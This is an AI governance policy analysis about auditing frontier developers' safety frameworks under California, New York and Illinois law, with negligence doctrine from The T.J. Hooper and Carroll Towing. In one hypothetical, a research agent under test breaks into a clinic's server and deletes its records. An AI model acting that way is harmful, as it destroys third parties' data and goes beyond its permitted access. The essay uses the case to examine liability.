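Suppose company A promises in its framework to test for dangerous cyber abilities "at appropriate intervals", while company B promises to run a listed set of tests every 90 days. Over a year, company A tests once and company B tests four times, but one of B's tests is ten days late. The auditor may have to report a deviation at B, but can report little at A beyond some criticism of its internal controls. Unless someone outside the companies supplies criteria, the audit will favour the company with the vaguer framework.

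Several groups could write them:

- **The companies**, through the Frontier Model Forum. They know most about testing, but they would be setting their own exam.
- **The accounting profession.** It knows how to make a criterion auditable, and the American accountants' institute has already joined AIUC in certifying AI agents. It knows much less about frontier models.
- **ISO and IEC.** Their rules require every requirement to be verifiable, but a full standard on a new subject is unlikely to be ready by January 2028.
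- **California.** The governor has signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). In a mid-2026 version of SB 813 that the California Assembly analysed, a state commission would write minimum standards based on the law and advanced ones based on emerging best practices.

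A California commission seems the most promising of these, if the signed law kept it. Illinois auditors could use its criteria without waiting for their own legislature to act. The commission would still need the companies' engineers to tell it which tests are worth running.

The criteria should also suit an annual audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers find new methods and developers release new versions. Major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about one in three while it was new. Findings about who can stop a release, or whether staff can access the model weights, stay accurate for longer, so an annual audit suits them better,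 with models tested at each release.

### How much detail does California need?

In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. They see the law mainly as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, with officials checking what companies disclose. They recommend strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

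If the purpose of a framework is to provide evidence, it needs enough detail for an official to compare two companies. An official could compare companies that write "Two outside teams test each model for ten working days, with its safeguards removed," but not companies that write only "We use outside testers." After a few years, the state could see whether companies with longer tests had fewer unexpected problems. SB 53 allows redactions, so companies can leave security wording that would help an attacker out of the public version.

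California may find it hard to share what it learns. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymous, aggregated form. If only a few companies file reports, removing everything that could identify them may leave little of use to people writing guidance. One member of the study's writing group has since moved to that office, so people there should already know the argument for better evidence.

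The evidence suggests that companies rely on existing standards most for security. Gomez and colleagues found that developers hold ISO and SOC 2 security certificates, but found little sign that any outside assurance covered compliance with their safety frameworks. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind expressed its security recommendations in levels defined in a RAND research report, which is neither a national standard nor an industry consensus. None of the nine elements that METR compared across 12 frameworks concerns the use of outside standards, so outsiders had hardly tracked the subject of SB 53's opening clause.

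### Voluntary guidance in a negligence case

Guidance can also carry legal weight without any of these statutes. In a negligence case, the person suing generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. American courts generally accept voluntary safety codes as evidence of what reasonable care required, but not as conclusive evidence, so a company that follows one gets no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity.

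The best-known case on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies did not supply them, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because receivers were cheap and reliable. Common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, he wrote, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

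The decision limits how far a company can rely on industry consensus as a defense. If all six frontier developers neglect a cheap precaution, a court can still find them all careless. Published guidance makes that finding easier because it shows that people knew of the danger and that a remedy existed.

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer tests a research agent with open internet access. The developer's security team has read the October practices but uses neither the recommended list of permitted addresses nor a monitored gateway. The agent breaks into a clinic's server and deletes its appointment records, and the clinic sues.

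The clinic would use the practices to show that the danger was foreseeable and the precaution was available. The developer might answer that the text is voluntary, that other companies also test without a gateway, and that the practices ask for a list only "where possible", and a list wasn't possible for this agent. The second answer fails under *The T.J. Hooper*. The third is better, but it doesn't explain why there was no gateway.

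Hand later suggested a way to think about such cases, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *P* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss if one happens. If a monitored gateway costs $30,000 and lowers the chance of a $4 million loss from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of $60,000, so leaving it out looks careless. Courts rarely have figures this precise. Evidence of what a practice achieves would help here too.

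The clinic could still lose. It has to prove that someone watching the gateway would have stopped the agent in time. The developer may deny owing any duty to a stranger. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, so the clinic would do better to stress the destroyed records than the lost fees. The October text would have been much weaker evidence if the accident had happened in June, before anyone could have followed it.

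The New York and Illinois acts give private parties no right to sue over violations, but both preserve duties and remedies under other law.

### Will companies write less?

Lawyers may well tell a developer to promise as little as possible in its framework, because a precise commitment is much easier for the attorney general to enforce and for a plaintiff to quote than a vague one. Engineers from competing companies may also be less willing to recommend a precaution in shared guidance if a court could later hold it against any company that didn't take it.

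Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the objection that enforcing developers' own rules discourages ambitious ones, but it is weak evidence because the company's main reason was competition. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that a rule stricter than ordinary care cannot create liability. This lowers the risk that ambitious rules will make a developer liable in New York courts, although the RAISE Act's penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework would still apply.

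On the other hand, a company that ignores guidance with no legal weight risks little beyond some criticism. By the end of 2025, eight of 20 companies had apparently not kept the voluntary promise they made in Seoul. California's legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

On balance, some legal force is worth having, but the current laws punish a company for breaking a precise promise and hardly at all for making a vague one. New York's requirement to write "in detail" helps a little. It would help more to require a minimum for each subject, such as the tests, their length and the results that would stop a release, and to reserve the larger penalties for leaving these out. Companies would then gain nothing by being vague about them, and could try stricter promises above the minimum with less risk.

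In November 2026 California officials recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. They also recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight on the first day of the new session, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it yet.
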